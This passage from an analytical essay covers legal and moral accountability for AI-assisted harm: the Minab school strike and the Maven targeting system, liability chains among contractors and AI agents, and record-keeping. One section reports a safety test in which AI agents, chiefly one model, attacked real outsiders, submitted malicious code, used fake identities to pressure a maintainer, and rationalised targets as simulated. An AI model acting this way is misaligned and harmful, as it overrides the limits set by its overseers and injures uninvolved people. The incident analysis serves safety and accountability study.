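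American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which specialists check the intelligence behind a target. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started vetting this one. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting for strikes on the opening day of a campaign. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also found it unclear whether anyone had asked for a comparison of old and new satellite images. Without that comparison, a reviewer had little reason to doubt the label.

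Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If the sources are right, warnings about targets in general would show that commanders should have ordered more checks, while a warning about this building could show that somebody knowingly ran the risk.

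Erfan recounts that Bloomberg's sources described cuts of about 90% to the Pentagon's staff for preventing civilian harm. CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such specialist reviewed the Minab site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the cuts, so responsibility for the missing review lies with someone far above the officers who handled the coordinates.

The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and lets staff plan strikes in a single program. Semafor reports that it reduces hours or days of work to minutes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the military relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Some CENTCOM staff reportedly expected it to detect stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not.

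The order for a large assault came in the last days of February, and more than 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. The staff had more time than that to examine many of the targets, because they had started before the order came. The less time there was between the order and the strikes, the more the staff had to accept what was already in the database. It is not publicly known who approved the school as a target, or what that person saw on the screen.

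### How much of the error was AI's

In the first weeks, officials played down the role of AI. The New York Times reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. Just Security noted that officials thought an AI error unlikely, and Semafor's sources blamed humans. Accounts from September and October list "overreliance" on AI as one of the causes.

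Those accounts are compatible. An AI system can contribute to a strike without choosing the target, either by speeding up the work until people stop checking or by leading them to think the program is checking. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly objects to asking only whether an AI system mistook a school for a military site. The false classification was already years old when the war began, and human reviewers had left it in place.

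Accounts differ more on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which the military used together with Maven. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that it helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Neither account shows that Claude had anything to do with the school.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If so, Maven may have worked as its makers intended, while its users relied on a check that nobody had promised them. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The change shows that such a check was possible, which bears on what was "feasible" under Article 57. It does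 not prove negligence, because companies often improve a product after an accident that was not their fault.

The most plausible conclusion is that AI was a secondary cause. Bad data put the school on the list, and speed and misplaced confidence then made it less likely that anyone would take it off. There is good evidence for the bad data, from satellite images and several independent news organisations. The claim about misplaced confidence rests on Bloomberg's anonymous officials, and the Pentagon's full report could strengthen or weaken it. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes former officials who take a similar view of the whole war. They say the systems largely did what they were programmed to do, and the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

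### The missing report

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit. President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran at first. By June he was saying "Mistakes are made", Crust News reports. Airwars reports that, as of that month, the military had not formally admitted harming civilians and had acknowledged only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the naval base.

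Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). CNN reported the same month that the Pentagon had held back a standard review of the intelligence failure. One official told CNN that CENTCOM had "locked down the investigation" and stopped others from looking into it.

On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the report at least until after the 3 November midterm elections, although it had been nearly complete for months. Crust News also carried the story, as did Common Dreams in *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The report does not seem to have appeared in the weeks after the election.

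Just Security argues that publishing an investigation's findings is a legal matter as well as a political one. The law requires states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations by their own forces, and Pentagon rules require a report and an investigation even before anyone has confirmed a violation. A secret investigation might technically satisfy those rules, but it would not give the families an explanation or let outsiders see whether the military had blamed the people who made the decisions or only those who handled the data.

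### Who could be responsible for Minab

The state's responsibility is the easiest to establish. The missile was American, and its target was visibly a school in satellite images. Human Rights Watch concluded in March that the strike violated the laws of war and was no "blameless mistake", because the military had not taken all feasible precautions. That judgement seems right even on the facts most favourable to the United States. The planners had time, the building could not move, and a recent image would have revealed the error. Just Security notes that, under American doctrine, targeting officers should use current intelligence from all sources instead of accepting inherited labels.

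The Rendulic rule makes little difference here. The analyst's note was not reasonably available to a commander, because nobody had connected the tool that held it to the database, but the satellite images were. A commander who signs off hundreds of targets cannot look at each picture personally, but can ask when somebody last did. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify the accuracy of its intelligence.

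Individual guilt is much harder to prove. Nobody in the chain is known to have realised that the building was a school, so the crime of intentionally attacking civilian objects does not apply. Command responsibility applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. CENTCOM's lawyers also reviewed targets, but a lawyer who relied on the same outdated entry would have found nothing wrong with the target.

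In September, the UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission based this finding on a reckless failure to verify the target, according to *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026). The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding.

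Lawyers critical of the strike also had doubts about the mission's reasoning. Rona thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the mission's analysis of the war crime while accepting that the United States committed crimes in the conflict. The mission's analysis has at least two difficulties. An indiscriminate attack is usually one that its planners do not or cannot aim at a specific military target, but this missile hit the building they had chosen, which they believed was military. The mission also had to infer recklessness without seeing the American investigation, because the United States had not answered its requests for information.

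If CNN's sources are right about the ignored warnings, recklessness becomes more plausible. Without their account, the evidence points to serious carelessness, which violates the duty to verify but is not usually a war crime. The repeated impacts need a separate explanation. If somebody learned after the first missile that children were in the building, Article 57 required that person to stop the rest. If the missiles were already in the air and nobody was watching, the fault lies in a plan that left no opportunity to reconsider.

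For individuals, Just Security suggests Article 92 of the US military's criminal code, which punishes dereliction of duty. A prosecutor would have to show that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it, but not that the accused meant to hit a school. This is the most realistic charge, but it applies only to people subject to military law, which leaves out most civilian analysts and company staff. It also fits the officer who failed to update a file better than it fits the people who made vetting optional, let the new database fall years behind schedule and cut the civilian-harm team, although their decisions probably did more to make such an error likely.

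### Maven in Somalia

The case of one school cannot show whether AI makes targeting worse in general. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study that Airwars published with The Intercept on 18 November, looks at an earlier period. According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, the military brought Maven's image-recognition programs to Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. The programs had been trained partly on thousands of hours of drone footage of the country. Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased after the programs were introduced, and finds no evidence that they reduced it.

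The finding of no evidence of a benefit is the stronger of the two. It matters because supporters of such systems often promise greater precision, which should have begun to show in early use. The increase is harder to interpret. The military keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so nobody outside can compare them with strikes that did not. Comparing periods is also unreliable because other things changed. In March 2017, months before Maven arrived, the Trump administration loosened its rules for attacks in parts of Somalia, and the number of strikes grew. That alone could have led to more civilian deaths. Outside counts of the dead are also uncertain in areas that few journalists can reach.

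One case in the study shows in more detail how such a program can mislead a commander. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most surveillance was trained on the compound. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. According to a survivor named Barakat, the people in the vehicle were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. Two of them died, and Barakat lost an arm. The military rejected the claim that it had harmed civilians and never released the results of a second review.

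If Barakat's account is correct, the program made no error in detecting the vehicle. The mistake was to treat the vehicle's presence as evidence about who was inside. A more accurate detector would not have helped, and might have made things worse by bringing more vehicles carrying innocent people to the commander's attention during a raid.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve every attack. It also calls for realistic testing, and for senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. Those who authorise or operate such weapons must do so with appropriate care and in line with the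 law of war.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Maven does not fit this definition when it organises intelligence and a person makes the decision, and neither does a Tomahawk that flies to coordinates an officer has entered. A weapon that selects its own targets therefore gets special scrutiny, but a program that helps people select 1,000 targets in a day may not, even though those people may have little time to disagree with its output.

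Devitt has proposed a way for commanders to keep control when events move too fast for them to decide each case. An *advance control directive* would set out what a system may do and under which conditions. The idea comes from medicine, where patients can record which treatments they would accept if they later became unable to decide. A commander could think the rules through with lawyers and engineers before the battle, and the document would show afterwards who had authorised what.

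The safety of such a directive depends on its conditions. A directive to strike the buildings of the naval base would have included the school, because the database listed the school as part of the base. A directive not to strike any building unless an analyst had examined an image of it from the past 30 days would probably have saved the school. It would also have slowed the campaign, and a commander should have to accept or reject that delay openly. A commander who signs an unsafe directive after weeks of thought has less excuse than one who makes a bad decision in seconds.

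Governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023, they asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so a single military power can block a binding text. The 2025 drafts would require human judgement and control suited to the circumstances, but they concern weapons that identify or select targets and engage them without a human operator. The duty to verify the target still governs a strike like the one on Minab, where people entered the coordinates and gave the order.

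## Clients, operators and suppliers: who pays for the damage

When a strike or a survey goes wrong, somebody has to bear the cost, even if nobody committed a crime. Suppose the truck that fell from the bridge and its load of water were worth £150,000, and the driver's injuries cost £80,000 in care and lost wages. Without a rule to shift these losses, the relief agency would bear the first and the driver the second. Some rules shift a loss according to who employed whom, and others according to who promised what or whose product was defective, so the agency and the driver may have claims against different parties.

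### Employees and independent contractors

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, however careful the employer was. If the drone firm's analyst glances at the photographs and carelessly approves a false label, the firm owes the driver compensation. The usual justification is that the firm profits from the work, chooses and trains the people who do it, and can insure against their mistakes.

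An employer is liable for an employee's wrong only if it is closely connected with the employee's job. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons did not have to pay when an employee with a grudge put colleagues' payroll data online. An analyst who faked a bridge report out of spite would be a harder case, because writing such reports was the analyst's job.

A party that hires an independent contractor usually does not pay for the contractor's negligence. In another case in 2020, the same court held that Barclays Bank was not vicariously liable for a self-employed doctor accused of sexually assaulting people during medical examinations for the bank. The doctor had a practice and other clients. The drone firm likewise runs its own business, so the army would not be vicariously liable for the firm's analyst. It would be vicariously liable if its own soldiers had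 read the photographs.

A client is not usually liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, which gives organisations a reason to hire contractors for risky work. Judges have made exceptions. A client that chose an obviously incompetent contractor is liable for its own carelessness. Some duties are also "non-delegable", which means that a party can give the work to somebody else but still has to pay if that person does it carelessly. In *McDermid v Nash Dredging* (1987), a deckhand was working on a tug under a captain from another company. The captain moved off before the deckhand had signalled that the ropes were clear, and a rope badly injured him. The House of Lords held the deckhand's employer liable because an employer's duty to operate a safe system of work is non-delegable.

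The driver might use this rule against the relief agency. The agency took care, but it left the safety of the route to others, and one of them may have been careless. It is less clear that the rule covers an army unit that the agency neither pays nor controls.

Vicarious liability also requires a wrong by an employee, which a classifier cannot commit. If the firm replaces its analyst with a second classifier, and it makes the same mistake a careless analyst would have made, the driver has to prove that some person was negligent in choosing, testing or using it. The firm has reduced its liability without making the survey safer. Some legal scholars would close this loophole by making the user of a program pay whenever the same conduct by a human employee would have been negligent. That seems fair for mistakes that people also make, but it gives little guidance on mistakes that no person would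 make.

### Subcontractors and indemnities

In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. An agent who appoints a sub-agent with the principal's authority is usually responsible to the principal for what the sub-agent does. An agent who only finds someone for the principal to appoint has to choose carefully, but is not responsible for that person's later mistakes.

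Contract law has a similar effect on the drone firm. If its freelance pilot surveyed the bridge carelessly, the army can claim from the firm without finding out which helper made the mistake.

In claims of this kind, each party can claim only against the party it contracted with, so a clause in one contract can prevent the injured party from recovering its loss. In *Calico Printers' Association v Barclays Bank* (1931), a seller asked its bank to arrange insurance for goods abroad. The bank passed the job to a second bank, which failed to do it, and a fire destroyed the goods. The seller had no contract with the second bank, and the first bank was protected by a clause in its terms. The seller therefore bore the loss, although the second bank was at fault.

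Judges have since made it easier to sue a party further along the chain. In *Henderson v Merrett* (1994), the House of Lords allowed investors in the Lloyd's insurance market to sue sub-agents directly for negligence. But Lord Goff thought that a building owner ordinarily could not sue a subcontractor in this way for poor work. The injured driver does not face this obstacle, because a claim for negligently caused injury does not depend on a contract.

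An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's loss. Suppose the army has paid the agency £150,000 for the truck and the water. The drone firm has promised to indemnify the army in full, and the supplier has promised to indemnify the firm, but only up to the £20,000 that the firm paid for the classifier. The army then recovers the full £150,000, of which the supplier bears £20,000 and the firm £130,000. If the firm is bankrupt and uninsured, the army may recover very little.

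A supplier that hid a known defect could therefore pay less than a firm that looked carefully at every photograph. (English law does not let a party exclude liability for its own fraud, so a supplier that lied to make the sale could lose the benefit of its cap.)

The indemnities also do not bind the driver, who never agreed to them. If both the firm and the supplier are legally responsible for the injuries, the driver can claim the whole £80,000 from either. Whichever pays can ask a court to make the other contribute a fair share. If one of them is bankrupt, the other bears the shortfall.

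### Defective components

Product liability makes the producer of a defective product pay for the harm it causes, without proof that anybody was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. European lawmakers wrote the original rules in 1985 with physical goods in mind, and lawyers argued for decades about whether the rules covered software.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product, and neither can exclude that liability by contract. If a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, a court must presume that its product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

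The directive would help the driver more than the agency. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for property used exclusively for professional purposes. The supplier might therefore have to pay for the driver's injuries but not for the truck or the water.

The supplier could reply that bad information, not a bad product, caused the accident. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that mistakenly recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, rather than two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was not part of what made it a newspaper.

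The firm's written report resembles that column, but the classifier differs because its purpose is to tell damaged bridges from sound ones. An American court drew a similar line in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a case brought by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court refused to treat the book as a product. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which it compared to a compass, and suggested that software that fails at its task might also be a product.

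Intermediaries can be liable for errors they did not introduce. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the Ninth Circuit upheld a ruling that the chart publisher Jeppesen was liable for a plane crash, even though its chart had accurately reproduced a faulty government procedure. A court that followed *Brocklesby* could make a firm that sold an automated map of passable bridges pay for errors in somebody else's data.

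A component maker has a defence if its part was sound and the fault lay in how another company used it in a larger product. A supplier that sold its classifier only for inspections in dry weather could blame a firm that built it into a flood-survey service. This defence would probably fail for the supplier in the bridge case, because it had advertised that its classifier could detect damage this faint and had known that muddy water confused it.

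### Duties under civil drone law

Drone law assigns each party's duties in advance. In the United States, Part 107, the current set of rules for small commercial drones, makes the remote pilot directly responsible for the flight. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that most commercial drones cannot fly beyond the pilot's view without an individual waiver, a serious limitation in disasters that stretch for dozens of miles.

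In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed Part 108, which would allow routine drone flights beyond the operator's visual line of sight (BVLOS). The law firm Knobbe Martens lists aerial surveying among the uses the proposal covers. Drones would fly no higher than 400 feet and take off from access-controlled sites, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. The drone-software company AirData says the main change in responsibility is that Part 108 is for organisations, whereas Part 107 is for individual remote pilots.

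| Party | Main duties under the proposal | A failure in the bridge survey |
|---|---|---|
| Flight coordinator, who takes the pilot's place | Watch the flight and intervene where the system allows it | Ignores a warning that the battery is failing |
| Operating company | Hold an FAA permit or certificate, appoint a supervisor, train staff and maintain the drones | Gives the flight to an untrained coordinator |
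| Data-service provider | Hold its own FAA certificate and supply the data that keeps drones apart | Leaves another drone's route out of its data |
| Manufacturer | Declare that the design meets accepted standards, and follow up safety problems | Tells nobody about a known navigation fault |

The proposal would also sometimes require pilots outside the chain to give way to drones. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) describes this provision, which covers crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position. Exceptions include aircraft using airports and those flying over the most densely populated areas. A volunteer searching for stranded families in an old light aircraft might share the blame for a collision with the survey drone. The FAA reopened public comment on the provision in January 2026, and a later Government Accountability Office report found gaps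 in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance.

None of this is law yet. The FAA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026, but its substance was not public, as Harrison (2026) noted in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*. The FAA missed Congress's 7 December deadline, and Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the rule was still under review the next day. Part 107 and its waivers therefore still apply, and the duties in the table could change.

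Even if Part 108 were in force, it would do little for the truck driver. Breach of a safety rule generally helps a claimant only if the rule was meant to prevent the kind of harm that happened. In *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a shipowner ignored a rule requiring pens for livestock, and a storm washed the claimant's sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the claim failed because the rule was meant to stop disease from spreading. Drone rules are mainly meant to prevent collisions and crashes. The survey drone flew over the bridge safely but took misleading photographs, so the driver has to rely on ordinary negligence and product liability.

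### Private contractors in military drone operations

A drone firm that works for an army is part of a large industry. Dickinson reports in *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors* that a 24-hour combat patrol by American Predator or Reaper drones can need up to 350 people, many of them contractors. The contractors maintain and fuel the drones, load weapons, help with take-off and landing, and study the video. The Air Force says they do not fly the targeting part of a mission or make targeting decisions.

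The second of these limits is hard to keep. Dickinson cites a 2013 *Washington Post* report suggesting that a contractor watching live drone video had in effect directed a Navy SEAL to a target. The contractor may not have had authority to give an order, but the SEAL had little other information to act on. A civilian contractor also oversaw the imagery screeners in the Uruzgan strike.

Hiring a contractor does not free a state from its obligations to other states. Under international law, a state is responsible for the conduct of private people who act on its instructions or whom it has empowered to exercise governmental authority. Victims seeking compensation in national courts are in a weaker position. The US Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue over the negligence of government employees, but it excludes government contractors and claims that arise abroad or from wartime combat. A villager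 hurt by a contractor's mistake overseas would probably have to sue the contractor rather than the US government.

The contractor may have a defence of its own. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine who had drowned in a crashed helicopter argued that its escape hatch was badly designed. The US Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if three conditions hold:

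1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment met them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

Some courts have applied the same test to services. Suppose the army had ordered only photographs of the bridge deck, and the firm delivered them. The firm would have a good defence if it had told the army that such photographs cannot show whether the supports are sound. If it had kept quiet about a limitation the army did not know about, it would fail the third condition.

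That condition gives contractors a strong reason to pass warnings up the chain. But a victim can still have nobody to sue, because the government is not liable for its contractor, who is in turn not liable for what the government approved. This is more likely in combat. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the passengers sued both the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an appeals court rejected all the claims. Courts have since disagreed about how far such protection should extend to contractors who break the military's instructions.

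Dickinson argues that contractors and automated weapons together fragment decisions about the use of force and make it much harder to hold anyone to account. For compensation, at least, a state could solve much of the problem by paying victims itself and then recovering the money from its contractor.

### Companies that blame their software

A company that uses software to deal with the public generally cannot avoid liability by treating the software as a separate wrongdoer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal rejected that defence, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It did not have to treat the chatbot as an employee or find out who had built it. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is simple enough for them to apply. If another company supplied the chatbot, the airline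 can try to recover the money under its contract with that supplier.

California has enacted a similar principle. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from asserting in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or should share the blame with somebody else.

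In the bridge case, the statute would prevent both the supplier and the drone firm from using the classifier's autonomy as a defense. To recover damages from either, the driver would still have to prove negligence or a defect, and a firm that had tested the classifier and studied the photographs might win.

### When an agent hires another company's agent

AI agents can now choose their own subcontractors. Suppose the drone firm uses a coordinating agent from company X. During the survey, this agent decides to send the photographs to an image-analysis agent from company Y, which calls an agent from company Z to remove glare from the water. Z's agent also smooths away a crack. Y's agent finds no crack, and X's agent reports that the bridge is open.

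Nobody at any of the companies chose this combination. Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that this lack of a decision complicates three kinds of legal claim. Product liability assumes that a manufacturer decided which components to use. An employer's liability requires a principal who authorised the agent's actions. Joint liability requires evidence of what each company's agent contributed, and exchanges between agents often leave no usable record. AB 316 solves none of these problems, because it rules out one defence without specifying which company should pay.

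The problem of authority seems smaller than Srinivasan suggests. The drone firm let its coordinating agent choose, much as a company may let a manager hire subcontractors the directors have never heard of. The agent's choice therefore counts as the firm's, and the firm would be responsible for Y's and Z's work as it would for a freelance pilot's.

*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) proposes a more forgiving standard. A person who carelessly picks the first AI agent may be liable for negligent selection. Once that agent chooses others, the paper predicts that claims will rest on negligent supervision instead. A firm that had supervised its agent sensibly would then not be liable, even if Z's agent did terrible work. That may be fair for a household whose assistant books a taxi through an unfamiliar service, but a professional firm that sells surveys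 should not be able to avoid its contractual duties by letting a program choose the subcontractors.

The objection about components is more serious. Under the new EU directive, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective component within its control, including one that somebody else added with its consent. If X's agent can call only services X has approved, X has consented to them. But if the agent can call anything it finds online, X could argue that it never consented to Z. Courts should be reluctant to accept this argument, because it would let X reduce its liability by exercising less control.

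The remaining problem is a shortage of evidence. If the driver can prove that Z's agent removed the crack, the driver can claim from Z. If nobody kept the original photograph, the driver may be unable to prove anything against any of the three companies. Srinivasan suggests that lawmakers choose between making the companies jointly liable for the whole loss, dividing it by fault, and presuming that the coordinating agent's developer is primarily responsible unless the developer proves otherwise.

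A presumption would at least give the driver someone to sue. It would be better applied first to the drone firm, because X may not have known that anyone was using its agent to judge bridges. The firm could then claim against X, Y and Z, and would be in a much stronger position than the driver to demand their records.

### How partial liability lengthens chains

Liability rules can also change how many links a chain has. Hoshino's *The Price of Over-Delegation* studies this with a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the others respond. A regulator first sets a liability share, γ, which is the fraction of the harm from handovers that developers have to bear. The developers then decide where to divide a sequence of tasks between AI agents. Each division adds a handover, which can lose context, increase the cost of auditing and make it less clear who is responsible.

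Hoshino shows that the developers are playing an "exact potential game" for every γ above zero. This means that when one developer alone changes its choice, a single function shared by all of them changes by exactly as much as that developer's payoff, so the developers' interests can be studied as one optimisation problem. If the number of divisions can vary continuously, the game has a single interior equilibrium. The over-fragmentation theorem states that this equilibrium has strictly more handovers than would be best for society whenever γ is less than 1.

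A simplified example with one developer and invented numbers shows why. Suppose that dividing a survey with d handovers gains the developer 12√d thousand pounds, because specialised agents work faster, but each extra handover gains less than the last. Every handover also causes £2,000 of harm, of which the developer bears the fraction γ. The developer therefore maximises

12√d − 2γd,

and chooses d = (3/γ)². Society would prefer to maximise 12√d − 2d, which gives nine handovers.

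| Developer's share of the harm (γ) | Handovers chosen | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | £18,000 |
| 0.75 | 16 | £16,000 |
| 0.5 | 36 | £0 |

With a share of one half, the developer still gains £36,000, but other people bear £36,000 of harm. Society loses a fraction (1/γ − 1)² of the possible net gain, and this formula does not contain the 12 or the 2. Hoshino proves that in the full model, too, the formula for the loss does not depend on the size of the workflow, the productivity of the agents or the scale of handover costs.

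If enforcement cost nothing, a regulator could remove the excess by setting γ to 1. But investigating accidents and pursuing companies is expensive, so the best γ in the model balances the benefit of raising it against the cost of enforcement. The remaining loss grows with the square of that cost. Cheaper ways of tracing responsibility are therefore especially valuable, since halving the enforcement cost would cut the remaining loss to about a quarter.

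The theorem holds in a model and does not establish that real developers divide work too finely. It is also easy to misapply. A regulator who penalised every handover equally would discourage sending the photographs to an independent engineer, which adds a handover but can reduce the risk to drivers. Charging developers for the harm itself would avoid this problem, and the liability firebreaks that Tomašev and colleagues propose would come close.

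*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models agents that operate people's online accounts, and finds that providers invest too little in safety when they are liable for only part of the harm and platforms or third parties bear the rest. It recommends certifying agents that meet verifiable standards. Platforms could refuse agents that did not meet the standards, but could not exclude those that did merely for being automated.

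### The UK security test of July 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, in 122 runs with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions against real people and organisations, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused to accept the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

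AISI was the operator, the two companies were suppliers, and the maintainer had no part in the test. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and, as a trusted tester, had switched off the companies' filters against misuse. Nobody had told the agents to attack outsiders or to stay off the internet.

The Record reported that this and similar incidents had raised questions about liability and disclosure. In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely. Four weeks later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discussed the AISI test together with three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems from another outside evaluator's environment.

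| | What AISI accepted | What Anthropic accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Test conditions | Its design choices partly enabled the behaviour, and errors in some task instructions made the challenge seem impossible | The incidents reflected a failure of operational security, and its own security drive had missed outside evaluations |
| Monitoring | It had no monitoring designed to watch these runs live | It had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the event |
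| Knowledge of the risk | It had not revisited an old judgement about internet access quickly enough as models improved | It had already described both of the model's main failings in published documents |
| The model | The agent pursued its goal in ways AISI had not anticipated | The model reasoned towards convenient conclusions and was willing to do harm to finish a narrow task |

The two accounts are largely compatible, and neither body blames the other entirely. Either a closed network or a better-behaved model would have prevented the attack on the software project. Each failure therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure, and neither body's failure reduces the other's responsibility.

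If the maintainer had approved the code and it had damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital's strongest negligence claim would probably have been against AISI, which had chosen the conditions and could cut the connection. AISI's security staff stopped every run within about an hour of noticing unusual traffic. AISI could reply that it had not expected behaviour this severe, but a body that tests whether models can carry out attacks has more reason than most to prepare for it. In October, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

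Anthropic could argue that its published documents had warned testers of the failings, but describing a model's character is not the same as telling testers to keep it off the internet. Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to running tests without internet access by default. It also asks them to confirm that the task is solvable, tell the model what is out of bounds and monitor each run live. If such terms had been in place in July, a court would have found it easier to decide who had failed to do what.

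Product liability would be less useful to the hospital, which could not claim under the EU directive because it is an organisation. An injured patient could claim but might still fail, because a company can defend itself by proving that it never placed the product on the market. AISI reports that the versions it tested were not commercially available.

Both bodies published further analyses on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the test in simulation for AISI and described the results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real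 people. Other companies' models gave similar results, but the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

These findings matter more for the next accident than for this one. A court would consider what the operator and the supplier could have foreseen. It would not need to decide what the model believed, because the model is not a defendant. After October 2026, neither the operator nor the supplier could easily claim to be surprised by an agent that attacks outsiders to finish a task.

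The hospital should be able to recover its whole loss from AISI, which could then seek a contribution from Anthropic, either under their agreement or through a court. The real maintainer, whose refusal kept the code out, probably has no claim against anyone, because negligence law does not usually cover time spent rejecting bad code.

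## Records that let someone answer for an error

A driver who cannot prove which company's agent smoothed away a crack may lose a claim for compensation. The lack of evidence can also spare people from having to explain what they did. In Bovens's terms, the drone firm in the bridge survey might be the actor and the army its forum. The firm would have to explain to the army how it checked the photographs, and might lose its contract if the explanation is poor. The army can judge the explanation only if somebody can reconstruct what the firm did.

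A party can therefore be at fault without being accountable. Suppose one of the firm's analysts approved the false label without opening any photographs. All five analysts on duty share one login, and the log records only "label approved, 10:42". The firm cannot find out which analyst to question, and the other four cannot clear their names.

Nian and colleagues call a system auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for an outsider to reconstruct what happened, check it against the rules and assign responsibility. They argue that no agent system can be accountable unless it is auditable. This is nearly right for the automated links in a chain, because nobody can ask a classifier what happened, and a language-model agent asked about a finished job may give a plausible but inaccurate account. The claim is too strong for people, since a careless analyst might confess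 or a colleague might remember what happened.

### What each link has to record

For the link between the firm's coordinating agent and the image-analysis agent it uses, a useful record might look like this:

| Question | Example entry | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who delegated? | Coordinating agent, under the army's order 31 | Whose choice the image agent was |
| To whom? | Image agent, version 4.2 | Whether a known defect affected this version |
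| With what authority and limits? | Label photographs of the deck, until 11:00 | Whether the agent exceeded its task |
| On what data? | Photographs 1 to 212, unedited | Whether someone had already removed the crack |
| Who approved the result? | A named analyst, 10:42 | Whether the firm provided the human check it had promised |

Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant entries, the record cannot show whether anyone broke the rule. For example, if the survey's log has no field for the approver, the army cannot tell from the log whether the firm carried out the human check its contract requires, however many entries the log has.

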